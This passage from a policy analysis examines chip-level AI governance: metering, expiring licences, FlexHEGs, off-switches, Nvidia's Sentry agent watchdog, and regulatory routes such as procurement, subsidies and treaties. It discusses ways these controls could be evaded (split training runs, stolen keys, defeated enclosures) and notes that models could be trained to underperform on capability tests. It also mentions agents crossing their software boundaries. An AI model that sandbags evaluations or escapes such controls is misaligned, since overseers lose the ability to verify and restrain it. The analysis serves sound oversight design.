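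Nvidia distinguished between controls built into hardware and software that the user controls. The optional version of Fleet Intelligence was acceptable under that distinction, since customers chose to install it and knew what it did. The November 2026 requirement is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because a cloud company that must run the software to keep buying chips doesn't really control it. The software is still not hidden, though, and Nvidia describes it as a way to verify chips rather than disable them.

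Nvidia has therefore shifted somewhat from its earlier position without contradicting it. Huang seems to have shifted too. Representative John Moolenaar said after the House interview that Huang had softened his opposition to legislation against chip smuggling, but this is Moolenaar's own account, and he supports such legislation.

Chinese officials have some reason for suspicion even if current chips contain no back door. American lawmakers have publicly discussed remote controls on chips, and Nvidia can change its software with an update, so inspecting today's version can't prove what the next one will do. Nvidia could let customers examine the location software's source code and refuse updates to it. But a customer could then keep a version with a known flaw and use the flaw to fake a chip's location.

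## What an AI-safety standard for chips would require

An AI-safety standard would require chips to help prevent dangerous uses of the models they run. Chip designers have built to functional-safety standards for well over a decade, but those address a different kind of safety, reducing the risk that a fault in a chip, such as a car's processor, will hurt someone. No standard for preventing dangerous AI use appears to be in force for chips as of 4 December 2026, although researchers have proposed several mechanisms that one could require.

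### Functional safety in cars

ISO 26262 has covered the electronics in road vehicles since 2011. The carmaker lists what could go wrong and rates each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (1 to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to stay in control (1 to 3). The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. In effect, a total of 7 gives level A, and each further point raises the level by one. Losing the brakes on a motorway scores 10, which gives level D. Hazards that score below 7 need only ordinary quality management.

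At ASIL D, random hardware faults should cause a dangerous failure less than once in 100 million hours of operation. A million cars each driven 400 hours a year would then have at most about four such failures a year. To meet this target, designers use error-correcting memory, circuits that test themselves, and lockstep processors, in which two cores run the same instructions and a comparator raises an alarm if the results differ.

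The standard requires independent reviewers at the higher levels, but they can work for the same company as the designers. ISO doesn't certify products, but private bodies such as TÜV SÜD and exida issue certificates when a designer or buyer wants one. In 2020 TÜV SÜD assessed Xavier, Nvidia's AI processor for cars, and rated it ASIL C for random hardware faults and ASIL D for the process meant to prevent design errors. That result applies only to Xavier, not to Nvidia's data-centre chips.

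Nvidia also has its own inspection laboratory, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. Nvidia says TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD, UL Solutions, exida, SGS and CertX recognise the lab as part of their certification process. Nvidia gains when systems built on its chips pass, so a buyer should ask how much of the testing the outside certifier did itself.

Designers pay for functional safety because few carmakers would buy a steering or braking chip without it. Data-centre operators have less reason to demand an AI-safety function. A carmaker whose chip fails faces recalls and lawsuits, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on people who have no contract with the data centre. Engineers can also estimate how often a chip will fail, but they have no comparable measure of how much a chip function would reduce the risk from AI. Governments or a group of very large buyers would probably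 have to create the demand.

### The closest existing rules and products

Existing AI-safety rules mostly apply to companies that develop models. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers' own figures. In April 2026 Ansari found that neither the EU, the United States nor the UK had an independent technical way to check those figures.

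A bipartisan US bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or shutdown of AI models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, July 2026). Such a law wouldn't necessarily require anything new in a chip, because a data centre can stop a model by cutting off its access to computing.

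Nvidia has introduced a safety function in hardware without being legally required to. Its Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, includes Sentry, a watchdog for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that Sentry runs on a separate networking processor, between the agent and its model, and can quarantine an agent that tries to cross its software boundary. Sentry is part of a reference design that customers can choose to use, and customers set the limits on their agents, so it can help a company control its agents without restricting what the company itself does.

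Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to keep such measures voluntary. He has consistently opposed government-mandated AI rules and argues that safety needs better engineering, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026).

### Usage metering

A meter would count the arithmetic operations an accelerator does. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against cheating, because firmware can access them and Nvidia designed them for debugging. A stronger meter would add protected circuits that sign the count with the chip's own key, which the manufacturer would certify.

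An inspector can learn little from one chip's operation count. An H100 running at 40% of its rated 16-bit speed would need about 800 years to do 10²⁵ operations, while 10,000 of them would need 29 days. The inspector has to know which chips worked on the same run and avoid counting any operation twice. The meter would therefore need to record connections between chips as well as arithmetic.

With those records, an inspector could check a developer's reported total, or confirm that a group of chips had not trained any model above an agreed size. A meter only records use unless the designer connects it to a limit. Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne describe a prototype that measures a chip's power use at high resolution. Power readings are hard to fake without altering the hardware, but they measure computation only indirectly.

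### Licences that expire

An expiring licence is a signed message that lets a chip work until a certain date or up to a certain amount of computation. The chip needs a public key to check the signature, a clock or counter that the owner can't reset, and firmware that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The chip doesn't need a network connection to check a licence, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, so an isolated data centre could receive new licences by physical delivery.

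Intel has sold server processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence, but no prototype that uses licensing for AI governance seems to be public. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might add licensing to accelerators already in use, though this would probably need substantial help from the chip designers. Auditors could then renew a licence only after seeing evidence that the owner was keeping to an agreement.

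The length of a licence limits how long thieves could use stolen chips. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 57 days. Thieves who stole a cluster like DeepSeek's with 90 days left on its licences could finish a run of that size, but with 7 days left they couldn't. If licences are very short, though, a breakdown at the licensing office could stop data centres that had done nothing wrong.

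Control over the signing key is equally important. According to *Resourced Authority* (2026), whoever holds this key is the governing authority. The paper suggests that the holder be a regulator, an escrow agent, or a group of stakeholders, a minimum number of whom must agree to use the key.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed chip security system whose rules could change after the chip leaves the factory. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description, proposed a secure processor with compliance firmware that several parties would sign jointly. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed the idea for ARIA, a British government research agency.

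In their design, a small computer called the guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and everything outside it. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, and it encrypts and signs what leaves. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If sensors detect a break-in, they trigger erasure of the secret keys and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the accelerator.

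Suppose two countries agree on a limit on training runs. Each guarantee processor would count the work of its own accelerator, and the processors would exchange signed totals. An inspector would receive only a signed statement that the whole run was under the limit, without the exact figure or any details of the model.

The same hardware could block an unlicensed large run, or let a model run only on particular machines with its safeguards switched on. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update every three months or block the accelerator. An owner could then not avoid a new rule by keeping old firmware. The power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of governments, or to someone in between.

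The guarantee processor would need a lot of encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's main links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11%. They guess that an overhead of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, and 5% if a regulation requires it. Encrypting the memory traffic would therefore add too much overhead unless designers included efficient circuits for the purpose.

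The enclosure is another engineering problem. IBM and Private Machines sell cryptographic devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating, but an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an attacker a way in.

A quicker option is to replace the network card that connects accelerators to other servers. Amazon already uses its own cards in Nvidia racks. But the card can't directly observe traffic on the separate links inside a rack, which can hold 72 GPUs. Apart from the power-measuring prototype, no FlexHEG hardware appears to exist yet, and Ansari reports that nobody has tested a complete design against physical attack.

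### Embedded off-switches

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each accelerator. Each block controls an essential circuit, such as one that routes data, and has a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number, and the block increases its allowance after checking the signature. Each operation reduces the allowance, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its circuit and the chip can no longer calculate correctly.

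Petrie's design lets the authoriser disable a chip by no longer sending it permission. This works even for a smuggled chip in a shielded building, which an "off" signal can't reliably reach.

A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attacks that measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the transistors, so space probably isn't the main obstacle.

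Signing the licences may be harder. If a data centre had 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, every renewal would take a billion signatures. A system that signed 100,000 a second could finish in under three hours, but a committee could not review each request, so it would have to approve rules for an automated system instead. An intruder in that system could unlock the chips.

Each chip contains only the public key, so an attacker can't extract the private signing key from it. But the designer fixes the public key in the circuit, so a new authority couldn't replace it if a treaty changed or someone stole the private key. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. The design has not been built.

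### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI computing on a four-step scale, from currently deployable to speculative. Several have versions at different stages, and the table lists each one by its version closest to deployment.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud providers' usage records; software that classifies workloads; power monitoring; analysis of trade data; on-site inspection; limits on cloud access; export controls; reporting under compute licences |
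| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; attestation with existing security hardware; limits on networks between servers; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research | On-chip metering; full attestation of a workload; proof of training; FlexHEG claims; embedded off-switches; remote disablement |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties sign |

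None of the eight deployable mechanisms requires a new function in the chip. A regulator who wants results in 2027 would have to rely mainly on cloud companies, inspectors and customs data. A chip standard could add location checks and attestation fairly soon, while almost everything more ambitious needs research.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature. The core of a treaty system would be metering, proof of training, FlexHEGs, off-switches, inspections and supply-chain controls. For proof of training, a developer saves copies of a model as it learns, and a checker repeats some of the training steps to confirm that they lead from one copy to the next. Proof of training and the three chip functions (metering, FlexHEGs and off-switches) all need research. But inspections could be used now, and governments already restrict some chipmaking equipment,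 so countries could begin verifying an agreement before the chip functions are ready.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts or any new tests. Companies and intelligence agencies may be further along than they have disclosed.

### Does dangerous AI need many advanced chips?

The case for putting safety rules in hardware assumes that dangerous AI needs a large number of advanced chips. If it doesn't, a rule on those chips would miss much of the danger. Today's most capable models need thousands of accelerators, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computing power needed for a given ability.

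If a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could train it in a month. If the requirement then falls by two-thirds each year, 1,000 H100s could do it in about five weeks four years later. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, or adapt an existing model, which Ansari says typically takes less than 1% of the original computing.

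Supporters can reply that the developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms, so they will probably reach each new ability first. A rule that covers them at that point gives everyone else a few years to prepare, for instance by fixing software that a model could learn to attack. That seems right, but the hardware may arrive too late to give them that time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with new built-in functions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. By then, an ability that worries governments today might no longer need a large cluster. The hardware would have to work against dangers that nobody has identified yet, which is a good argument for rules that can change.

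Such a rule would also not cover chips already in service. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that their share will fall as new chips spread, but the old chips will still work. Completing a 10²⁵-operation run in a month takes 10,000 H100s, or only 0.05% of the AI computing power that designers had sold by the end of 2025. A 10²⁸-operation run would take 10 million H100s for a month, so old chips are a much smaller problem for very large runs. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that FlexHEGs could govern only the frontier of AI.

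Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari, though it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest runs. A meter in every chip would still count the computation even if inspectors never found the sites.

### Can a chip function recognise the use that matters?

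Training a dangerous model and training a translation model both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so one accelerator's work reveals very little about what is being trained. Software that examines signals such as power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it on work that someone was trying to disguise.

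False alarms would be a problem even if no one disguised their training runs. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95% of training runs and 95% of other jobs, and that 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. Most training is harmless, so officials would still have to work out which of the 95 mattered.

A standard could avoid some of this by giving the chip an easier task. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could declare their computations and the guarantee processor would check only whether the declarations were accurate. Or the chips could count operations, and people could then test the models from the largest runs. A developer might split a run to stay under the limit for testing. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory be split into 58 runs. But each run after the first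 would have to start from the model the previous one produced, so signed records of the inputs and outputs would probably reveal the connection.

Harmful use of a finished model is harder to recognise, because an accelerator does much the same arithmetic whether an agent is answering customers or breaking into a computer. A check on the agent's access to networks and files, such as Sentry's, is more likely to detect the difference.

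A FlexHEG could also require a model to pass an automated test of its abilities. Developers could deliberately train a model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues warn that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Chip functions therefore look much more promising for limiting total training than for judging what a model is doing.

### Could the hardware withstand a state that owns it?

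A government might break an agreement secretly or openly, and the hardware needs different protection in each case. Petrie and Aarne, like Ansari, consider tamper evidence enough against secret cheating. A government that openly abandons the agreement doesn't care what inspectors find, so the hardware would have to disable the accelerator before anyone got past the controls. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

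That cost matters because a serious violation would usually take thousands of chips. If removing each of Petrie's 10,000 security blocks had a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, an attacker who had to remove them all would succeed with fewer than one chip in 20,000.

The calculation applies only to attacks that someone has to repeat for every block. All blocks with the same design have the same flaws, and a stolen signing key would unlock every chip that accepts it. Petrie therefore recommends several block designs with different cryptography. He mainly wants the blocks to withstand a secret private project with a budget of about $1 billion, and he describes withstanding a state as a more ambitious goal.

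States also have options that private attackers usually lack. Ansari considers the most serious danger to be a back door that a state inserts during design or manufacture, because it could affect an entire production run. Baker and colleagues would combine chip functions with separate monitoring devices, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, so that a state would have to evade all of them. An imperfect chip could then still be useful, but only if the other methods don't rely on the same compromised hardware.

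### Who could hold the keys?

Foreign buyers have good reason to worry about chips that someone else can switch off. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column from November 2026, Sharma calls such chips a risk to national technological sovereignty. But he also reports no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting to remotely disabling chips over an export violation.

Proponents suggest dividing control among several governments. This is less reassuring when licences expire, because the chips stop working if the governments do nothing. If five governments hold keys and all five must sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing, while if one signature is enough, any one of them can authorise a forbidden training run. Requiring three signatures is probably the best balance, since it would then take three governments to do either, but three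 allies could still shut down the chips of the other two by refusing to sign.

Petrie and colleagues include a further protection among their possible baseline rules: a list of workloads that no later rule can block. The list would have to keep ordinary services running while excluding dangerous training, which again requires telling the two apart.

Privacy also depends on the keyholders. A guarantee processor can access everything that enters or leaves the accelerator. If its code is public, outsiders can check that it reports only agreed facts, such as whether a total is below a limit. But, as with Nvidia's location software, whoever approves updates could change what it reports. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which would exclude most universities and small companies.

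### A standard that requires only reports

A standard could require chips to report on their use without giving anyone the power to stop them. The keyholders could not then shut down a country's data centres, and tamper evidence could replace self-destructing enclosures. Governments would have to respond to violations with sanctions or other pressure, as they do with most treaties.

An AI-safety standard for chips would have to specify what the chip counts, how it signs the result and how it records its connections to other chips. An independent laboratory would need to test these functions, and inspectors would need a way to tell whether someone had opened a chip. Publishing the results of paid attempts to defeat the system would give foreign buyers and regulators better reason to trust it than the designer's assurances would.

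Ansari advises governments to fund research on the immature mechanisms and not to pass laws that assume these already exist. For metering, that could mean paying for a working prototype on one current accelerator and letting outside teams attack it. Until a prototype has survived such attacks, it would be premature to make most of the world's AI chips depend on a licence to run.

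## Routes outside export law: purchasing, subsidies, accords and treaties

American export law doesn't cover a TPU that Google installs in Iowa and never sends abroad. A government that wants such a chip to meet a standard needs another way to influence its maker. It can set conditions when it buys chips, subsidises a factory or approves a merger. It can also adopt a standard that engineers have written, negotiate a treaty, or ask companies to sign an accord.

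### Purchasing

Any buyer can write a requirement into a contract, and a supplier that wants the order has to meet it. Governments do this through procurement rules, which apply to many agencies at once.

Section 5949 of the defence act that Congress passed in December 2022 will bar federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. The ban starts on 23 December 2027. A contractor that finds or suspects such a chip in its products has to tell the government within 60 days. It may rely on its suppliers' certificates and doesn't have to pay for an outside audit. Congress gave companies five years to adjust and let agencies keep equipment they already had. The section excludes certain manufacturers, but Congress could also use a purchasing rule to require chips to have a function, such as attestation.

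Federal agencies buy too few accelerators for their purchasing requirements to change the whole market. In October 2025 Nvidia, Oracle and the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs at Argonne National Laboratory. If those are B200s, their computing power equals that of about 250,000 H100s, a little over 1% of the AI computing power sold by the end of that year. Agencies also rent computing, and cloud companies that serve them must use cryptographic modules certified under FIPS 140. But Amazon and Microsoft keep separate data-centre regions for government customers, so a federal requirement may not apply to the machines other customers use.

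The largest private buyers have more influence. Five companies account for over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a clause that all five put in their contracts would affect most of the merchant chips sold.

Similarly, in 2006 Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded a council that sets security standards for payments. Laboratories test the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs, and a terminal has to erase its secret keys if someone opens it. Terminal makers accept these rules because banks and shops want approved devices.

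The card companies had a strong motive because fraud was costing their industry money. Cloud companies have little reason to order a function that lets a regulator inspect them. They could also face an antitrust case if they jointly refused to buy from a designer that didn't comply.

### China's instructions to its buyers

China's government can direct what a large part of its market buys, and combines that power with pressure from its regulators. In May 2023, after a security review, its cybersecurity regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying Micron's products. In 2025 the same regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20. Beijing also cited security when it discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, according to *Trump Says the US Will 'Referee' Nvidia's Chip Talks with China* (Alleyne, 2025). The government published no technical test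 that an improved H20 could have passed.

That November, Reuters reported stricter instructions for data centres that receive state funds. New ones had to use Chinese AI chips, and those less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed.

Chinese buyers have in effect set a minimum performance as well. In December 2025 Huang said he didn't know whether China would accept the H200, adding, "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China; they won't accept that," according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). American law sets an upper limit on what Nvidia may sell in China, so if the Chinese minimum is above that limit, Nvidia has nothing to sell there. This has more or less happened. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said there were few Chinese orders for the H200, according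 to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

The instructions have probably helped Chinese designers. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, as The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported. But a buyer loses its leverage over a supplier once it stops buying. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so it now has little commercial reason to change a chip because a Chinese regulator asks.

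### Subsidies and the Intel shareholding

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip factories in the United States. A company that accepts an award may not substantially expand advanced chip production in China or other countries of concern for ten years. It may increase the capacity of an existing advanced plant there by no more than 5%. If the company breaks this condition, the Commerce Department can take back the whole award.

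The awards went to most of the important manufacturers, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron, SK Hynix and the packaging firm Amkor. The conditions therefore bind Taiwanese and Korean companies by contract, even for their factories outside the United States.

A contract like this could also cover chips that export law can't, such as those TSMC makes in Arizona for American data centres. The government could have made TSMC's $6.6 billion award conditional on accepting orders for AI chips only from designers that met a standard. It didn't, and TSMC finalised its contract in November 2024, so adding such a condition now would require TSMC's agreement and probably more money.

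Subsidies give a government little influence over chip designers. Nvidia, AMD and Google own no large chip factories and received none of these manufacturing awards. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in as much as the whole $39 billion programme in under five weeks, so the company would be unlikely to accept an unwelcome condition for a share of it.

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, a stake of about 10%. It paid for them with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business.

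As part of the deal, the government gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the profits from it. It exchanged enforceable conditions for shares that carry very little formal control. Its informal influence may be larger, since Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign two weeks before the deal and then changed his mind. But as the owner of a tenth of Intel, the government also loses money when the company's costs rise, so it has a financial reason to avoid imposing an expensive standard on Intel, or to choose one that hurts AMD more.

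### Merger conditions

A country's competition authority can attach conditions to a merger between two foreign companies if those companies sell enough there. China did this in 2020, when Nvidia bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox for about $7 billion.

Besides its conditions on supply, China's market regulator barred Nvidia from forcing customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's equipment together. It also required Nvidia to keep its GPUs working with other companies' networking products, and Mellanox's products working with other companies' accelerators. The compatibility requirement covers how an AI chip connects to other devices, so it comes fairly close to a product standard. The regulator can check compliance itself or through an outside trustee. Its later investigation of Nvidia showed that a merger condition can cause trouble years after the deal, particularly once another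 country's law forbids part of what the condition requires.

A regulator can also let a deal fail by not deciding in time. In August 2023 Intel abandoned its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, because it had not received China's approval by the deadline. Intel paid Tower a $353 million termination fee.

This power applies only when one company wants to buy another, and Nvidia can avoid seeking approval by licensing technology and hiring staff, as it did with Groq. American and European authorities would also have to link any condition to a loss of competition. They could probably justify requiring Nvidia's chips to work with rivals' equipment, but a duty to record training runs would be very hard to defend in court.

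### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's term for AI. The one-page accord has no legal force, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

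The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints most of the accord. The accord's duties apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Each company is to monitor what its models can do during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that they don't hack into other systems. An internal team has to make sure those controls work, and an outside auditor assesses them independently. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

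All of this concerns models, and the text doesn't require a chip designer to add a security function, record how customers use its chips or check who the customers are. One general sentence makes every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", which could include a GPU, but none of the four controls would test one. Nvidia also trains and publishes its own Nemotron models, so it may have duties as a model developer, but it has promised almost nothing as a chip designer. The same applies to Google and its TPUs.

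Nvidia had made a similar promise in September 2023, when it and seven other companies agreed to internal and external security tests of their AI systems before release, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

Even if the accord had covered chips, it would have missed some of the main designers. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, didn't sign either.

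The companies mostly check themselves. They choose their own auditors, and the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Trump said about ten people would watch over the effort. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and three other officials. It is to coordinate federal policy, not inspect companies, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027.

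On 3 December, officials met all six companies and announced the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a minimum standard to check against. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*, the companies also said the audits themselves need standards, and they plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

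Recent events at Nvidia raise doubts about how much a board committee can restrain a chief executive. Huang, who signed the accord for Nvidia, resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board said it didn't intend to reinstate him, but it reinstated him on 23 November, three days after Trump publicly urged it to, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Nvidia had planned for its new chief compliance officer to answer to a board committee, but now says the officer will report to Huang as well as the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*.

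Still, the accord's text allows that its steps may later become law. The proposed FRONTIER Act contains many of the same principles, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A signatory that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might already face a case for deceiving its customers. The law firm also warns that regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

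### Standards bodies

Engineers from the companies that make and buy chips write most of the technical standards for them. Memory makers and chip designers both belong to JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards. In April 2025, JEDEC published the standard for HBM4, the memory in Nvidia's Rubin. It specifies up to 2 trillion bytes a second for each memory stack. Each of Rubin's eight stacks runs at 2.75 trillion, for a total of 22 trillion, because Nvidia wanted more speed and its suppliers found a way to provide it. Companies follow voluntary standards when that helps their products work together, and exceed them when it suits them.

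The members of ISO and IEC, the international bodies that have a joint committee on AI, are national standards organisations. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The United States and China both take part, and many of their delegates work for companies. Since 2022 BIS has let American companies share some technology with blacklisted companies such as Huawei for standards work. Rival chip makers can therefore still discuss a common specification in these committees.

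The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip for PCs, shows how a voluntary standard can become hard to avoid. A TPM stores keys and can attest to the software a computer has loaded, much as newer circuits do for accelerators. AMD, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft were among the founders of the group that wrote the standard. The Pentagon began requiring TPMs in its new computers in 2007. The group published version 2.0 in 2014, and Microsoft required it in new Windows PC models from July 2016. No general law required a TPM, but a PC maker that left it out could no longer get new models certified for Windows.

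A company with a similar position in AI could do the same. Nvidia could make its CUDA software run only on chips with a certain security function, though that would affect only its own chips. A cloud company could require the function in every accelerator it installs.

European law uses a more formal method, in which the European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a product that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers can still prove compliance in other ways, but following the standard is usually cheaper.

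These standards take time to write, and the companies that will bear the costs do much of the writing. The European Commission wanted the first standards for the EU's AI Act by April 2025, but the committee writing them missed the date. Countries can also reject a standard they don't trust. China, for example, developed its own alternative to the TPM, partly to avoid relying on foreign cryptography.

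### Treaties and the US–China dialogue

A treaty binds governments, which then bind companies through national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that this can work for an industry whose products are mostly harmless. Under the convention, plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year of certain industrial chemicals, such as phosgene, must declare it, and international inspectors can visit those that make more than 200 tonnes. Governments negotiated the convention for over a decade before they began signing it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

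An AI treaty could count accelerators or training runs the way this one counts tonnes. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* sets out a detailed scheme. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in its memory. Inspectors would collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that explained them. Governments would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up a hidden stock. This tracking relies on very few companies being able to make the chips.

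Baker and colleagues' plan would depend less on any one device because it combines chip functions with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Both plans require governments to let foreigners check some of their most valuable computers, which could expose secrets. If the treaty also halted the most advanced training, countries would lose some benefits of AI, and the United States would give up its lead.

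The United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but apparently not about controlling it through chips. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI risks. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said his side had taken national-security export controls "off the table" in the trade talks, and neither government's account of the summit mentioned those controls, according to The Korea Times.

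Bessent said in November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep humans in control of them. It would also set up a channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

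When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. In the interview reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Bessent also discussed American limits on chip exports and Chinese demand for chips, but not as part of the leaders' agreement. He expected no change in policy on Nvidia's exports. A function built into a chip could do little to verify the military promise, because the chip's calculations don't show whether a person approved an attack.

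Leaving chips out probably made these agreements easier to reach. In KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sarah Beran, a former American diplomat who worked on China, gave the "fear of chokepoints" as one reason AI is so hard to discuss. But if the two governments ever agree to limit training, they will have to discuss chips or find another way to check each other's data centres.

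In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the United States and its partners affirm a shared commitment to economic security and call a reliable supply chain indispensable to it. These are statements of purpose, so a laboratory couldn't test a chip against them.

### The six routes compared

The times in the table come from the cases above, so a new requirement could take more or less time.

| Route | Who is bound | Are foreign makers reached? | Time to take effect | How compliance is checked |
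|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Suppliers that want the contract | Yes, if they sell to that buyer | Five years for Section 5949; a private contract can take effect at once | Suppliers' certificates, or laboratory tests if the buyer demands them |
| Public money | Companies that accept it, mostly manufacturers | Yes, if they build where the money is offered | Over two years from the CHIPS Act to TSMC's final contract | Reports to the government, which can reclaim the award |
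| Merger conditions | The merging companies | Yes, if they sell enough in the country | Once the merger is approved, if there is one | The competition authority or an outside trustee |
| Voluntary accords | Nobody in law | Only if they sign | Three to four months for the White House accord's first steps | The company's own team, its auditor and its board |
| Standards bodies | Nobody, until a law or a powerful buyer requires the standard | Yes, if they sell where it is required | About two years from TPM 2.0's publication to Microsoft's requirement, plus the time to write it | The maker, a laboratory or the buyer |
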